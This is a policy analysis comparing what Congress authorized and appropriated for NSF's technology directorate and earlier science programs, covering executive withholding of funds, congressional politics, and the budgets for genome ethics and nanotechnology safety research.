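NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) began as the $100 billion core of the Endless Frontier Act. Congress authorizes a sum for TIP each year, but it appropriates money for NSF's research account as a whole, and the agency decides how much TIP gets.

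| Fiscal year | TIP authorized | TIP budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,500m | about $880m | 59% |
| 2024 | $3,350m | $618m | 18% |
| 2025 | $3,550m | $618m | 17% |
| 2026 | $3,800m | $901m | 24% |
| Total, four years | $12,200m | about $3,017m | 25% |
| 2027, president's request | $4,100m | $350m | 9% |

The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the FY2025 budget and the FY2027 request. The FY2023 and FY2026 figures come from Widder (2026), an essay in *IMHO* by a longtime advocate for the foundation who thinks TIP has harmed the agency.

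Only about half of TIP's $3 billion was new money. When NSF opened the directorate in March 2022, it moved in programs from elsewhere in the agency, including its small business grants. Those programs totaled $369 million in FY2021 and would have cost about $1.5 billion over four years at that level, which leaves roughly $1.5 billion in growth.

TIP's authorization kept 16% of the original $100 billion. If its budget stays at $901 million in FY2027, TIP will have received about $3.9 billion over five years, or 4% of the original amount. Counting the fellowships in NSF's education account would not close the gap between authorization and funding.

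Congress gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in FY2026, the same as in FY2024, so TIP's growth came at the expense of the rest of the agency. NSF raised TIP's budget by 46% and cut the six older research directorates by a total of $860 million, or 16%. According to Widder, only about a third of that money went to TIP, and most of the rest went to cross-agency programs, overhead and polar research. The 2020 bill's protections for NSF's older work were meant to prevent such cuts.

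Congress had also tried to prevent these cuts. The FY2026 spending agreement said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY2024 level, but all six of the older directorates did. In June 2026, *Eos* relayed reporting from *Science* in which unnamed sources suspected that NSF was making room in its budget for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program of contracts with independent research teams. Widder places X-Labs within TIP and notes that the FY2026 appropriation doesn't mention the program and that NSF has not explained the cuts.

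The regional technology hubs did worse than NSF as a whole. Congress authorized $10 billion for them over five years and provided $500 million in FY2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. It appropriated only $41 million for FY2024. In December 2024 it added $500 million through the annual defense act, to be paid from a sale of radio spectrum. That brought the program's total to about a tenth of its authorization, with nearly half of the money coming from outside the yearly spending bills.

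The hubs could also lose the agency that runs them. The president's FY2027 budget requests only enough money to close the Economic Development Administration, the Congressional Research Service reports. The Senate bill would keep the agency open with $357.8 million for development assistance, down from $400 million in FY2026.

The semiconductor programs in the same act had no such gap, because the act itself appropriated $50 billion to the Commerce Department's chip fund.

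### Earlier promises to NSF

Congress has promised NSF rapid growth several times before. The figures below are calculated from the Congressional Research Service's funding history. "Promised growth" is the increase from the last budget before the period began to the amount authorized for the period's final year. The final column gives the share of the authorized increase over a flat budget that Congress funded.

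| Years | Promised growth | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of total | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY1989–93 | 104% | $14.0bn | $11.6bn | 83% | 56% |
| FY1998–2000 | 19% | $11.2bn | $11.0bn | 99% | 89% |
| FY2003–07 (2002 act) | 104% | $37.7bn | $27.9bn | 74% | 28% |
| FY2008–10 (2007 COMPETES Act) | 38% | $22.1bn | $19.5bn | 88% | 42% |
| FY2011–13 (2010 COMPETES Act) | 21% | $23.5bn | $20.7bn | 88% | 4% |
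| FY2023–26 (CHIPS and Science Act) | 102% | $62.1bn | $36.7bn | 59% | 5% |

Congress has come closest to funding the full amount it authorized when that amount was modest. Each of the three laws that set out to double NSF's budget received less than 85% of the total it authorized, while each of the three more modest laws received more than 85%. In the 1970s, when authorizations were usually only slightly above the existing budget, NSF typically received more than 90% of the authorized amount. A low share therefore partly reflects an ambitious authorization, and sponsors could raise it by asking for less.

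The 2002 act is the closest precedent for the 2022 act. It authorized NSF to grow from $5.5 billion in FY2003 to $9.8 billion in FY2007, but the agency received $5.9 billion that year. The COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010 then set a slower schedule. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calculates that at the pace of actual appropriations after 2007, a doubling planned for seven years would have taken eleven.

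The 2007 act is arguably an exception, though. The economic stimulus law of February 2009 gave NSF an extra $3.0 billion, which the table leaves out. With that money included, NSF received $22.5 billion over the three years, 102% of what the act had authorized. But that $3.0 billion was a one-time response to a recession, and NSF's regular budget didn't rise to match. A lab can more easily use one-time money to buy equipment than to hire permanent staff.

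The timing gives little reason to think that the authorizations raised NSF's budget. In FY2001 and FY2002, when no authorization was in force, Congress increased the budget by 23%. It then authorized a doubling and took five years to provide another 22%. The budget also grew by 28% between FY2013 and FY2022, again without an authorization, and is now slightly lower than when the CHIPS and Science Act became law in 2022. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because recessions, wars and spending caps affected the same years, and NSF might have lost more without that act. But if authorizing a doubling had much influence on appropriators, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

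Widder goes further, arguing that authorizations have harmed NSF. Each one since 2007 has given the agency new duties without enough money to carry them out, so NSF has to pay for them out of older programs. On this view, the gap between the authorized and appropriated sums measures how much work Congress ordered but did not fund. TIP fits this description well, because NSF now has to support this additional directorate on a FY2026 budget with almost exactly the same purchasing power as its FY2006 budget.

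The same essay contains some evidence for the other side. The FY2027 request would cut TIP, which exists by statute, by 43%. It would abolish the social sciences directorate, which has no statute of its own. Being written into law has not brought TIP its money, but it may be one reason the administration proposed to shrink it and not to close it. (TIP's focus on AI and other favored technologies is another.)

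### Programs outside NSF

The Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky industrial research with companies, grew quickly and then lost most of its funding. Congress created it at NIST in 1988 and gave it its first $10 million in FY1990. The Clinton administration made it a centerpiece of technology policy, and funding reached $341 million in FY1995. Republicans then took control of Congress, and many of them regarded the program as corporate welfare. They failed to abolish it but cut it heavily the following year, and by FY2007 its funding was down to $79 million.

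The law authorizing the Advanced Technology Program hardly changed between 1990 and 2006, but the program's funding rose more than thirtyfold and then fell by three-quarters. Its funding depended much more on who controlled Congress and the White House than on its legal status. The 2007 COMPETES Act replaced it with the smaller Technology Innovation Program, authorized at $100 million for its first year. Congress provided $65 million that year and nothing after FY2011.

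The National Academies proposed ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, in 2005, with a budget of $300 million in its first year and up to $1 billion a year later on. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 authorized $300 million for FY2008, but Congress appropriated none of it. The agency did not begin operating until the 2009 stimulus provided $400 million. In FY2011 it received its first substantial regular appropriation, $180 million of the $300 million authorized.

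President Trump's first four budgets later proposed to eliminate ARPA-E, but Congress raised its funding to $427 million by FY2021. This is less than half of what the National Academies had hoped for, but ARPA-E's survival suggests that getting the first appropriation is harder than keeping later ones. By the time of those budgets, ARPA-E had a track record and grantees in many states, which it lacked in 2008.

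ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, received its first funding before Congress had passed a full authorizing law. President Biden requested $6.5 billion for it in the FY2022 budget, and Congress appropriated $1.0 billion, or 15%. In December 2022, Congress set out the agency's powers and structure in detail and raised its budget to $1.5 billion, which it provided again in FY2024. The three years of appropriations totaled $4.0 billion, still well below the first request. The 15% compares an appropriation with a president's request, so it isn't comparable with the NSF figures. The case does show that appropriators can start a program quickly if they want to, without waiting for another committee.

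### Why did the NIH doubling succeed?

The main counterexample is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the primary federal funder of medical research. Congress raised its budget from $13.6 billion in FY1998 to $27.1 billion in FY2003 through five yearly increases of roughly 15%.

Congress doubled NIH's budget without an authorization like NSF's. The Senate had endorsed doubling in a nonbinding vote in 1997, but the important supporters were on the appropriations committees. Arlen Specter, a Republican, and Tom Harkin, a Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee that wrote NIH's budget, and John Porter, a Republican, chaired its House counterpart. They didn't need to persuade another subcommittee to fund what they had promised. The Endless Frontier Act's Senate sponsors, by contrast, were a party leader and a member of the Commerce Committee.

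The federal budget was also in surplus from FY1998 to FY2001, which made increases much easier. But NSF had the same advantage, and its budget grew by 55% over the five years in which NIH's doubled, so the surplus can't be the whole explanation. NIH also had the support of patient groups for almost every major disease and of medical schools across the country. And the money went to existing institutes through an existing grant system, so there was no argument about which agency should do the work or how to run it.

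Congress kept its promise to double NIH's budget, but it had made no promise about funding after that. The budget was nearly flat after FY2003, and for about a decade inflation reduced what it could buy. Universities had hired staff and built facilities because they expected further growth, and competition for grants became much fiercer.

These cases don't give a reliable success rate. They are well known because the proposals were large or the results were surprising, and they mostly leave out programs that Congress authorized and then forgot. They all concern research, which depends on yearly appropriations more than many other federal activities do. NSF's 39-year record is complete but covers only one agency, and the years covered by the same law are not independent of each other.

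A large authorized sum is weak evidence that money will follow. Congress has never doubled even NSF's budget within the period set by the authorizing law, though NSF is a long-established agency with support in both parties. The two programs that received large sums quickly, NIH in 1998 and the semiconductor fund in 2022, had the backing of people who could write the appropriation themselves. It is hard to tell from two examples whether that backing caused the success or merely accompanied political popularity.

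### Can the president hold back the money?

Money that Congress appropriates may still not reach the people it is meant for. Since 2025, the Trump administration has used several methods to withhold, redirect or take back science funding that Congress had already provided.

Emergency spending rules let the president withhold some of the money Congress appropriates. Congress had labeled NSF's $234 million construction budget for FY2025 as an emergency requirement, which kept it outside the spending caps and helped Congress fit more into the bill. But the law released such money only if the president also designated it as an emergency, which gave him a veto over individual items. In March 2025, Trump declined to designate the construction budget, and NSF lost access to it. Across the whole CJS bill, he released $1.441 billion of the $2.0 billion in emergency funds, according to the Congressional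 Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025).

In FY2026 the administration spent slowly. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its awards ten days before the fiscal year ended. By the end of the year, NSF had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Without that $1.4 billion, NSF's FY2026 budget would have been about $7.35 billion, not far from the $7.0 billion that the House committee proposed and Congress rejected in the final act.

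A staff shortage may explain part of the delay, since NSF reportedly lost a third of its workforce in the first half of 2025. But the White House budget office (OMB) also had direct control over the pace, because it releases appropriated money to agencies through orders called apportionments and can attach conditions to them. In one such order, published in OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, OMB restricted NSF to payroll and legally required payments until the agency submitted a detailed spending plan.

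NSF can still award the withheld money until 30 September 2027, if OMB allows it, because NSF's research appropriation lasts for two years. According to a later order on OpenOMB, an estimated $1.7 billion of that appropriation carried over into FY2027. Some carryover is ordinary, so this figure need not match the $1.4 billion.

If NSF has not awarded the money by then, the administration could cancel it through a pocket rescission. By law, a president who asks Congress to cancel an appropriation may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If the request comes fewer than 45 days before the money expires, the money lapses even if Congress does not act. The administration used this method to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025. In September 2026 it tried again with nearly $1 billion, most of it for programs serving refugees and unaccompanied migrant children,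 according to PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026). The Government Accountability Office has called pocket rescissions illegal, according to an update from the University of Washington, and senior appropriators in both parties have accused OMB of breaking the law. The same method could be used on science funding, although neither the 2025 nor the 2026 cancellation was mainly about science.

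Recipients have also lost money that never depended on yearly appropriations. The Biden administration had chosen a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the national semiconductor research center that Congress funded in the CHIPS and Science Act. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the arrangement unlawful and took back up to $7.4 billion that the department had committed to Natcast. The Commerce Department kept the money, so semiconductor research did not necessarily lose it, but Natcast lost nearly everything it had been set up to manage. Lutnick had already withdrawn $210 million in awards to technology hubs that May, leaving the appropriation in place and saying that he would run a new competition.

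### What the Senate's FY2027 bills would protect

Senate appropriators have responded to some of this in their FY2027 drafts. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that wants stronger protections, describes the main provisions for NSF. The Senate committee rejects the plan to abolish the social sciences directorate, notes that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to directorates, and requires grant competitions to be announced on time. Agencies would also have to report more to Congress about their spending plans. Another provision would keep universities' overhead recovery rates at their FY2024 level, and the House bill has similar language.

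The House bill otherwise leaves NSF more freedom. It does not mention the social sciences directorate, and it would merge the separate science education budget into the research account, which would make it easier for NSF to spend the education money on something else.

Several of the Senate's protections, including its defense of the social sciences directorate, are weak because they are in report language, which is not law. NSF has just ignored a limit on cuts that the FY2026 agreement stated as a precise percentage. A reporting requirement would let appropriators find out about withheld money sooner, perhaps in time to act, but it would not make OMB release the money. To require that, Congress would probably need to put minimum amounts for particular directorates into the text of the act. If the administration still refused to comply, Congress would have to rely on the courts or its own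 leverage.

If Congress passes an ordinary stopgap, none of the new provisions will take effect on 11 December. NSF would then enter 2027 with its FY2026 rate of funding, the FY2026 rules it has already disregarded, and about $1.7 billion in research money left over from the year before.

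## Why does Congress change these proposals so much?

There are at least six explanations for what Congress did to the Endless Frontier Act, and each fits some of the changes better than others. The largest single change came in May 2021, when the committee's substitute removed roughly $55 billion. This change is the hardest to explain because little of that money went anywhere else.

### Committees and their agencies

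Each Senate committee oversees particular agencies, so a bill that gives an agency new work also gives its committee more influence. The Commerce Committee handles NSF, and the Energy and Natural Resources Committee handles the Energy Department. In April 2021, the energy committee's leaders held a hearing to complain that the Endless Frontier Act ignored their department. Joe Manchin, the chair, listed the bill's ten technology areas and asked two witnesses with ties to the department whether it worked on each, and they said yes every time (Thomas 2021, *Manchin Seeks to Include DOE in Endless Frontier Push*). John Barrasso, the senior Republican, asked what the bill would mean "for the future of this committee's work on science and technology".

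A month later, Ben Ray Luján's $17 billion amendment gave them much of what they wanted.

A committee that is defending its territory can still have a good case. The national laboratories do classified work and have counterintelligence staff, which universities mostly lack. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, recalled that a decade earlier his previous laboratory had fired employees for hiding their part in a Chinese recruitment program. But another witness said negotiating a contract with the department could take a year or more.

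Two facts suggest that jurisdiction was not the main cause. First, the Commerce Committee voted to take money from an agency it oversaw, and its chair, Maria Cantwell, co-sponsored the amendment. She had also taken part in the energy committee's hearing, though, so her loyalties may have been divided. Second, the House Science Committee wrote the bills for both NSF and the Energy Department's research. It had no rival committee to satisfy, but it still proposed a directorate less than half the size of the Senate's.

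### Benefits for home states

Todd Young, the bill's Republican sponsor, blamed the Luján amendment on senators who wanted money for laboratories in their own states. *Pork Barrel Politics* (Evans 2011) gives political scientists' standard explanation for this motive. Members of Congress want to be reelected, and they can believably claim credit for a local project but rarely for a national policy.

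The amendment's supporters were open about the local benefits. In *Blackburn, Colleagues Secure Amendment to Invest $17 Billion in National Laboratories* (2021), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Blackburn praises Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Tammy Duckworth praises two laboratories in Illinois, and Shelley Moore Capito praises one in West Virginia. But most of the 23 senators who voted for the amendment came from states with none of the department's 17 national laboratories, so local benefits can't fully explain the vote. They better explain Cantwell's lunar lander amendment, which stood to help a company from her state.

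Researchers disagree about how much a seat on the right committee is worth. Berry and Fowler (2015), in *Cardinals or Clerics?*, found that senators on the Appropriations Committee secured more than twice as much earmark money as other senators in the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010. But senators who joined the committee in the second of those Congresses had been getting nearly as much before they joined. Berry and Fowler then used decades of spending data to compare members who gained or lost committee seats with members who didn't. An ordinary seat on Appropriations made no detectable difference. The chairs and senior minority members of its subcommittees did bring home more, but only from programs their own subcommittee funded.

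Hegde (2008), in *Political influence behind the veil of peer review*, did find an effect for ordinary members, even at NIH, where outside scientists score grant applications in a system designed to keep politics out. In its reports on NIH from 1984 to 2003, the House subcommittee never directed money to a named institution, but it did urge the agency to study particular diseases and topics. Each additional subcommittee member from a state was associated with 5.9% more NIH money for institutions in that state, and 8.8% more for state universities. Hegde argues that members promoted the topics their local researchers worked on.

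The two results are hard to reconcile. *The Distributive Politics of Grants-in-Aid* (Rosenstiel 2024) suggests one reason some studies find nothing. Rosenstiel examined 37 education programs that divide money among the states by formula. When a senator became chair of the committee in charge, the senator's state gained, but so did states with similar populations and poverty levels, because the same formula applied to them. A simple comparison between the chair's state and the rest would therefore understate the chair's influence. But this explanation can't settle the disagreement, because Rosenstiel found no committee effect in the House, where Hegde did.

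Even the larger estimates of the effect of local interests are modest. Hegde attributes about $0.9 billion of the $20 billion that NIH awarded in 2003, or under 5%, to the interests of House subcommittee members. By comparison, the technology directorate lost about 70% of its proposed funding in one day. Local interests probably explain where some of the money went better than they explain why Congress cut so much.

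### Why projects start, grow and survive

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) is the best-known study of politics in technology programs. It covers six federal programs: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels.

Companies spend too little on research because competitors and customers get much of the benefit, which gives government a sound economic reason to pay for it. But Noll (2003) points out in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* that politicians act in response to organized groups that stand to gain or lose, rather than for this reason. A program is easiest to start when an issue such as energy independence is in the news and companies or laboratories are ready to do the work.

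Once a program exists, its managers have a reason to make it bigger. Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that researchers know small projects don't last long, and that they can get stability by making a project "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right". A large project employs people in many districts, so members of Congress have to answer for lost jobs if it is canceled. Requiring companies to share the cost should end bad projects when the companies pull out, but Cohen and Noll (1995) argue in *Privatizing Public Research* that Congress tends to take over the companies' share of a large project instead.

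Success can also endanger a program. If the government backs several competing technologies, some companies will lose customers to competitors that had federal help, and the losing companies will complain. Noll writes that the government canceled its satellite and solar cell programs too early, after promising starts, because the technologies had begun to create losers. On his account, Congress tends to abandon good projects as well as keep poor ones.

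The Clinch River reactor in Tennessee is the standard example of a poor project that survived. It was meant to demonstrate a breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rise and Demise*, the Atomic Energy Commission needed a large new project by the mid-1960s because it had finished its main job of enriching uranium. President Nixon liked the jobs and the votes they might bring. The economic case assumed that electricity use would grow quickly and that uranium was scarce. Cohen said it was clear by 1975 that neither was true, but work continued for another eight years, with subcontractors all over the country. As the cost rose, the government cut other breeder research to pay for it.

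In 1972, government and industry had planned to split the $500 million cost of the Clinch River breeder reactor. Congress then capped industry's share at $250 million, however high the cost went. In 1977, Representative Coughlin proposed that the government pay no more than half of any overruns once the cost passed $2.5 billion. The House rejected his amendment 206 to 196, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977), a scorecard from the League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the reactor. Congress ended the project in 1983. The next year, the House voted 229 to 171 against cutting $43 million from research originally designed to support it, according to the League's *Nuclear Breeder Versus Safe Energy Research* (1984).

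Cohen considered the satellite program the only one of the six that was clearly worth its cost, and the solar cells a technical success. She called the other four failures because the government continued them after learning that they probably wouldn't work, not because they lost money.

The book's six cases can't establish a general rule, and even large projects sometimes end. Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971, after environmental groups organized against it. The book also deals mostly with expensive hardware, whereas the Endless Frontier Act would mainly have paid for research grants and centers. Its account of organized groups still fits what happened in 2021. The new directorate had no employees, grantees or contractors to defend it, while the national laboratories had all three. If a new program with no organized supporters outgrew established ones, that would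 be evidence against the theory. The semiconductor fund doesn't count as such evidence, because the chip companies lobbied for it.

In 1995 Cohen and Noll also doubted that the Advanced Technology Program, which helped some companies in an industry and not others, could keep that approach if its budget grew greatly. They expected trouble from companies that felt unfairly treated. The cuts that soon followed resulted from the Republican takeover of Congress, so Cohen and Noll were right that the program was vulnerable but only partly right about why.

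### Building a majority

Members sometimes add local benefits to a bill because they want them. According to Evans, leaders may also offer such benefits to win votes for a bill they care about for other reasons. A bill that seems likely to pass also attracts proposals that could not pass alone.

For example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's floor substitute, amendment 1502, added an overhaul of all federal "Buy America" laws, which favor American-made goods, starting on page 1,071, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Schumer Substitute for Endless Frontier Act* (2021). A week later, Senator Chris Coons called up an amendment to the substitute that would create a foundation to raise private money for energy technology, according to the U.S. Congress's record of the debate. One of his co-sponsors was Barrasso, who had attacked the bill in April and now had a reason to want it to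 pass.

Cantwell defended the Luján amendment in similar terms. According to Ambrose, she recalled the same tension over the COMPETES Act of 2010 and told the committee that Congress couldn't debate NSF's research "without having a debate about the DOE lab structure". The final Senate vote somewhat supports this view, because the bill got only eight votes more than the 60 it needed to end debate.

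It is much harder to show that a particular addition won a particular vote. Ted Cruz, for example, added restrictions on nuclear cooperation with China and was not among the four senators who opposed the bill in committee, but he might have supported it anyway. Additions can also reduce support. Young warned that the Luján amendment would drive away some of the bill's original sponsors. The coalition theory would be weaker if many senators had won provisions and then voted no.

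The practice also helped the bill's sponsors, whose science provisions became law in 2022 as an addition to the chip subsidies.

### Objections to industrial policy

Some members didn't think the government should choose which technologies to promote. At the Commerce Committee's hearing in April 2021, Cantwell warned against a "planned economy strategy" and argued that private investors judge projects more carefully because their own money is at risk. Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, warned against competing with China by "copying its strategy". Mike Lee asked when federal research spending would begin to replace private spending. According to Ambrose, Kelvin Droegemeier, the former White House science adviser, replied that nobody had the tools to say.

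Some evidence supports the concern about replacing private money. Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* studied companies that applied to a federal grant program for small businesses in the early 1990s. Each grant of about $500,000 reduced a company's own research spending by an estimated $530,000. That estimate covers only the publicly traded companies in the sample, which may have needed the money less than the others.

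This does not reflect a general Republican objection to science funding. *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman et al., 2025) compared 171 federal science and research accounts from FY1980 to FY2020. After adjusting for the size of the total budget, it found that Congress appropriated about $150 million more per account when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under Republican presidents. With controls for economic conditions and other factors, the differences were similar in size but no longer statistically significant. However, research accounts at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, received less under Republican presidents. A dislike of industrial policy might be expected to show up there, but this is one result among many, and the data end before President Trump's recent attempts to cut science funding.

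Senators Mike Lee, Ron Johnson, Cynthia Lummis and Rick Scott cast the four committee votes against the Endless Frontier Act. Objections like theirs probably did not control the markup, since the bill's total cost rose above the 2020 total instead of falling. In 2022 Congress also gave chip companies $39 billion for factories and equipment, which is much more clearly industrial policy than research grants are.

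But these objections may help explain the missing $55 billion. Wicker said the substitute protected NSF's "core basic research mission", which could reflect a dislike of industrial policy, caution about the cost, or a wish to protect university scientists.

### Spending limits and divided committees

When Congress limits total spending, new research money has to come from another program. In 1993, Congress and President Clinton agreed to hold discretionary spending at roughly that year's level, without adjusting for inflation. Cohen and Noll write that Congress then cut the president's next research request by $4.4 billion, mostly to pay for other domestic programs. NSF's budget also fell in FY2024, under caps set by the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023.

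However, caps can't explain the cuts of May 2021, because no caps were in force and the committee was only authorizing money. There is also some evidence that programs don't simply compete for a fixed total. Noll found that federal spending on defense research and on civilian research had generally risen and fallen together since the 1950s. If the total were fixed, one should have grown at the expense of the other.

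The split between authorizing and appropriating committees explains the later shortfall better. Authorizers can take credit for promising a large sum, which appropriators then have to find. Jerry Moran, who served on both kinds of committee, had warned that the bill's amounts would be hard to appropriate, but he was not among the four who voted against authorizing them.

Appropriators can also change how a program works. In the early 1990s, a Defense Department program funded technologies with both military and civilian uses, and its authorizing law required open competition for all the money. For FY1994, appropriators used a committee report to reserve more than a quarter of the program's budget for a list of projects they had chosen, many of them in California. The program's director persuaded Congress to withdraw the list, but only by paying for the projects with other funds.

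On its own, the split between authorizers and appropriators should make authorizations too large, but in 2021 the Commerce Committee made this one smaller. Cantwell suggested a possible reason at the April hearing, when she asked how her committee could "bolster the confidence of our appropriation allies" in the sums it recommended. A smaller sum might have looked more believable to appropriators. If that was the reason for the cut, it didn't work, because they still funded very little of the increase.

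### Did Congress damage the bill?

Eight days after the markup, Samuel Hammond of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, criticized the committee's changes in *How Congress Ruined the Endless Frontier Act* (Hammond, 2021). He cared most about the directorate's independence. He wanted it to have "embedded autonomy", a term he took from the political scientist Steven Vogel. The government would set clear goals and check progress, but leave the work to an organization that was close to industry and free to take risks. It would hire flexibly, give prizes and contracts to companies, and support production as well as discovery. Hammond thought the committee had done the opposite by putting the directorate under officials with other priorities and building in the influence of universities and established companies.

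He also calculated that only 15% of the directorate's remaining $29 billion was for its core research, with the rest reserved for scholarships, testbeds and similar purposes. But the 2020 bill, which he admired, had reserved at least 80% of its money for such purposes and for NSF's existing directorates. The share left for core research had hardly changed, although the sum was much smaller.

Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, agreed with Hammond about the additions but not about the directorate. In a committee statement on the day of the markup, he complained of "hundreds of special interest provisions" and the lack of a "cohesive vision". But he welcomed the changes to the NSF provisions and the larger role for the Energy Department, both of which Hammond considered losses. Lucas wanted a focused bill with growth that Congress could sustain. His committee's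 bill would have doubled NSF's budget in five years.

The scientific societies in FABBS wanted to protect the research that NSF already funded. FABBS thought the original directorate might overshadow the rest of the agency and preferred the smaller one with ordinary leadership. Under the Senate bill, NSF's existing programs would have grown by more than 40% by FY2026, although the directorate would still have received almost 45% of the agency's budget.

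So these critics and supporters were judging the bill by different standards, and they could disagree about whether a change damaged the bill or fixed it. The growth that Lucas and FABBS hoped for did not happen. The House committee's bill would have authorized $17.9 billion for NSF in FY2026, but Congress appropriated less than half of that. Lucas's plan was no more sustainable in practice than the one he criticized.

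FABBS was right that a smaller directorate would not dominate NSF. The new directorate received about 10% of the agency's budget in FY2026. Its small size and ordinary governance didn't protect the older research directorates from cuts that year, but the new directorate didn't cause most of those cuts.

Hammond's complaint about the money looks less important now than it did in 2021. Congress has funded only a quarter of the directorate's reduced authorization, and there is little reason to think a larger authorization would have led it to provide more. His complaint about independence is stronger. A law can give an office its own hiring rules and leadership without an annual vote, so Congress could have kept those features while cutting the budget.

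Nobody can observe how the original directorate would have performed, but researchers can test part of Hammond's argument by checking whether its successor funds mainly established universities and companies, how quickly it signs contracts and whether it ends failing projects. NSF recently started X-Labs, its contracts with independent research teams, under the ordinary governance he expected to prevent such experiments, which counts somewhat against his argument. But a future NSF director could end X-Labs just as easily, since no law requires the agency to continue it.

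## How have safety and assessment programs fared inside earlier technology policy?

Since 1993, federal law has required the genome institute at NIH to spend at least 5% of its research money on studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genome research. The institute's program for this work received $23.5 million in FY2023. Federal nanotechnology research has no such rule, and only about 2% of its budget goes to safety and related work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technologies for Congress, had its own founding law, board and budget. That law is still in force, but the office has had no funding since early 1996.

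### The genome program's 5 percent

NIH and the Energy Department jointly ran the Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence all human DNA. Its ethics budget began as a decision by James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome office, who announced in 1988 that he would spend part of the project's money on addressing its social consequences. The share was about 3% at first and soon rose to 5%. The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) program opened in 1990 with $1.6 million.

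The *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993* made the percentage a legal duty. The provision, now in *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, requires the institute's director to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for its genome work. Because this minimum is in the statute, it binds the institute in a way that report language would not. The director may spend less only after certifying to a committee in each chamber that too few proposals met NIH's review requirements. To use this exception merely because it wanted the money for something else, the institute would have to make a claim that ethics researchers could easily dispute.

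The amount set aside also depends on which budget the 5% is taken from. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) describes it as a share of the institute's budget for outside researchers, which excludes the research the institute does itself. On that base, the program's funding grew fifteenfold between FY1990 and FY2023, not adjusted for inflation. Its supporters did not have to win a separate vote each year. When Congress doubled NIH's budget between FY1998 and FY2003, for reasons that had little to do with ethics, the program could grow along with the institute.

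The 1993 provision applied only to NIH. The Energy Department ran a parallel ethics program from 1990, and its *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Research* lists grants only up to 2001. The comparison with NIH is suggestive at best, since the Human Genome Project ended in 2003 and genetics was never the department's main focus.

The ethics program has a secure budget but limited independence. The institute that funds genome research also runs the program and chooses its grantees. Outside researchers propose most of the topics. In FY2023, 71% of the money went to research and training grants that they had initiated. This gives them some freedom from the institute's agenda, but nobody has to answer the question Congress or a regulator needs answered that year. A grantee who finds a problem can publish it but has no power to delay a genome project or change its design.

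In 1992, the House Government Operations Committee concluded that the program lacked a dependable way to turn research into policy and called for an independent body to do this. Congress wrote the 5% into law the next year without creating such a body inside the program.

NHGRI points to several cases where it thinks the research did have influence. Studies of privacy and discrimination "contributed momentum" to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, and work on gene patents informed the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that naturally occurring genes can't be patented. NIH also used the program's research in writing its policy on sharing genomic data. The data policy is probably the best evidence of the three, because NIH both paid for the research and wrote the policy. The act and the ruling had many other advocates, and it is hard to say whether either would have happened without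 the program. The act also came 18 years after the first grants.

### Nanotechnology safety as a budget category

Nanotechnology means working with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where substances can have different properties, such as greater strength or chemical reactivity. These differences make nanoscale materials useful, but they also mean that tests of the ordinary material may not show whether the nanoscale version is safe to inhale.

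The National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000, coordinates research across 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions. Congress gave it a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, which dealt with environmental, health and safety concerns but did not guarantee safety research a fixed share of the money. The act's spending authorizations ended with FY2008. The House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to renew them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013), but the Senate did not act on its own version. Bills in later Congresses also failed.

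Regular appropriations for nanotechnology rose to $1.9 billion in FY2010 and fell to $1.4 billion by FY2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. They exceeded $2 billion by FY2024, but the share going to safety research shrank.

| Period | Safety category | Whole initiative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2005–12 | nearly $650m | roughly $15bn | about 4% |
| FY2024 | $53.9m | $2,248.3m | 2.4% |
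| FY2025, estimate | $49.1m | $2,122.4m | 2.3% |
| FY2026, president's request | $15.5m | $1,449.1m | 1.1% |

The first row draws on the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*, which gives a total of almost $18 billion since FY2001. Subtracting about $3 billion for the four years before the safety count began leaves roughly $15 billion. The other rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026). They cover "responsible development", which includes ethical and social questions as well as safety research, so the decline in safety research alone may be steeper.

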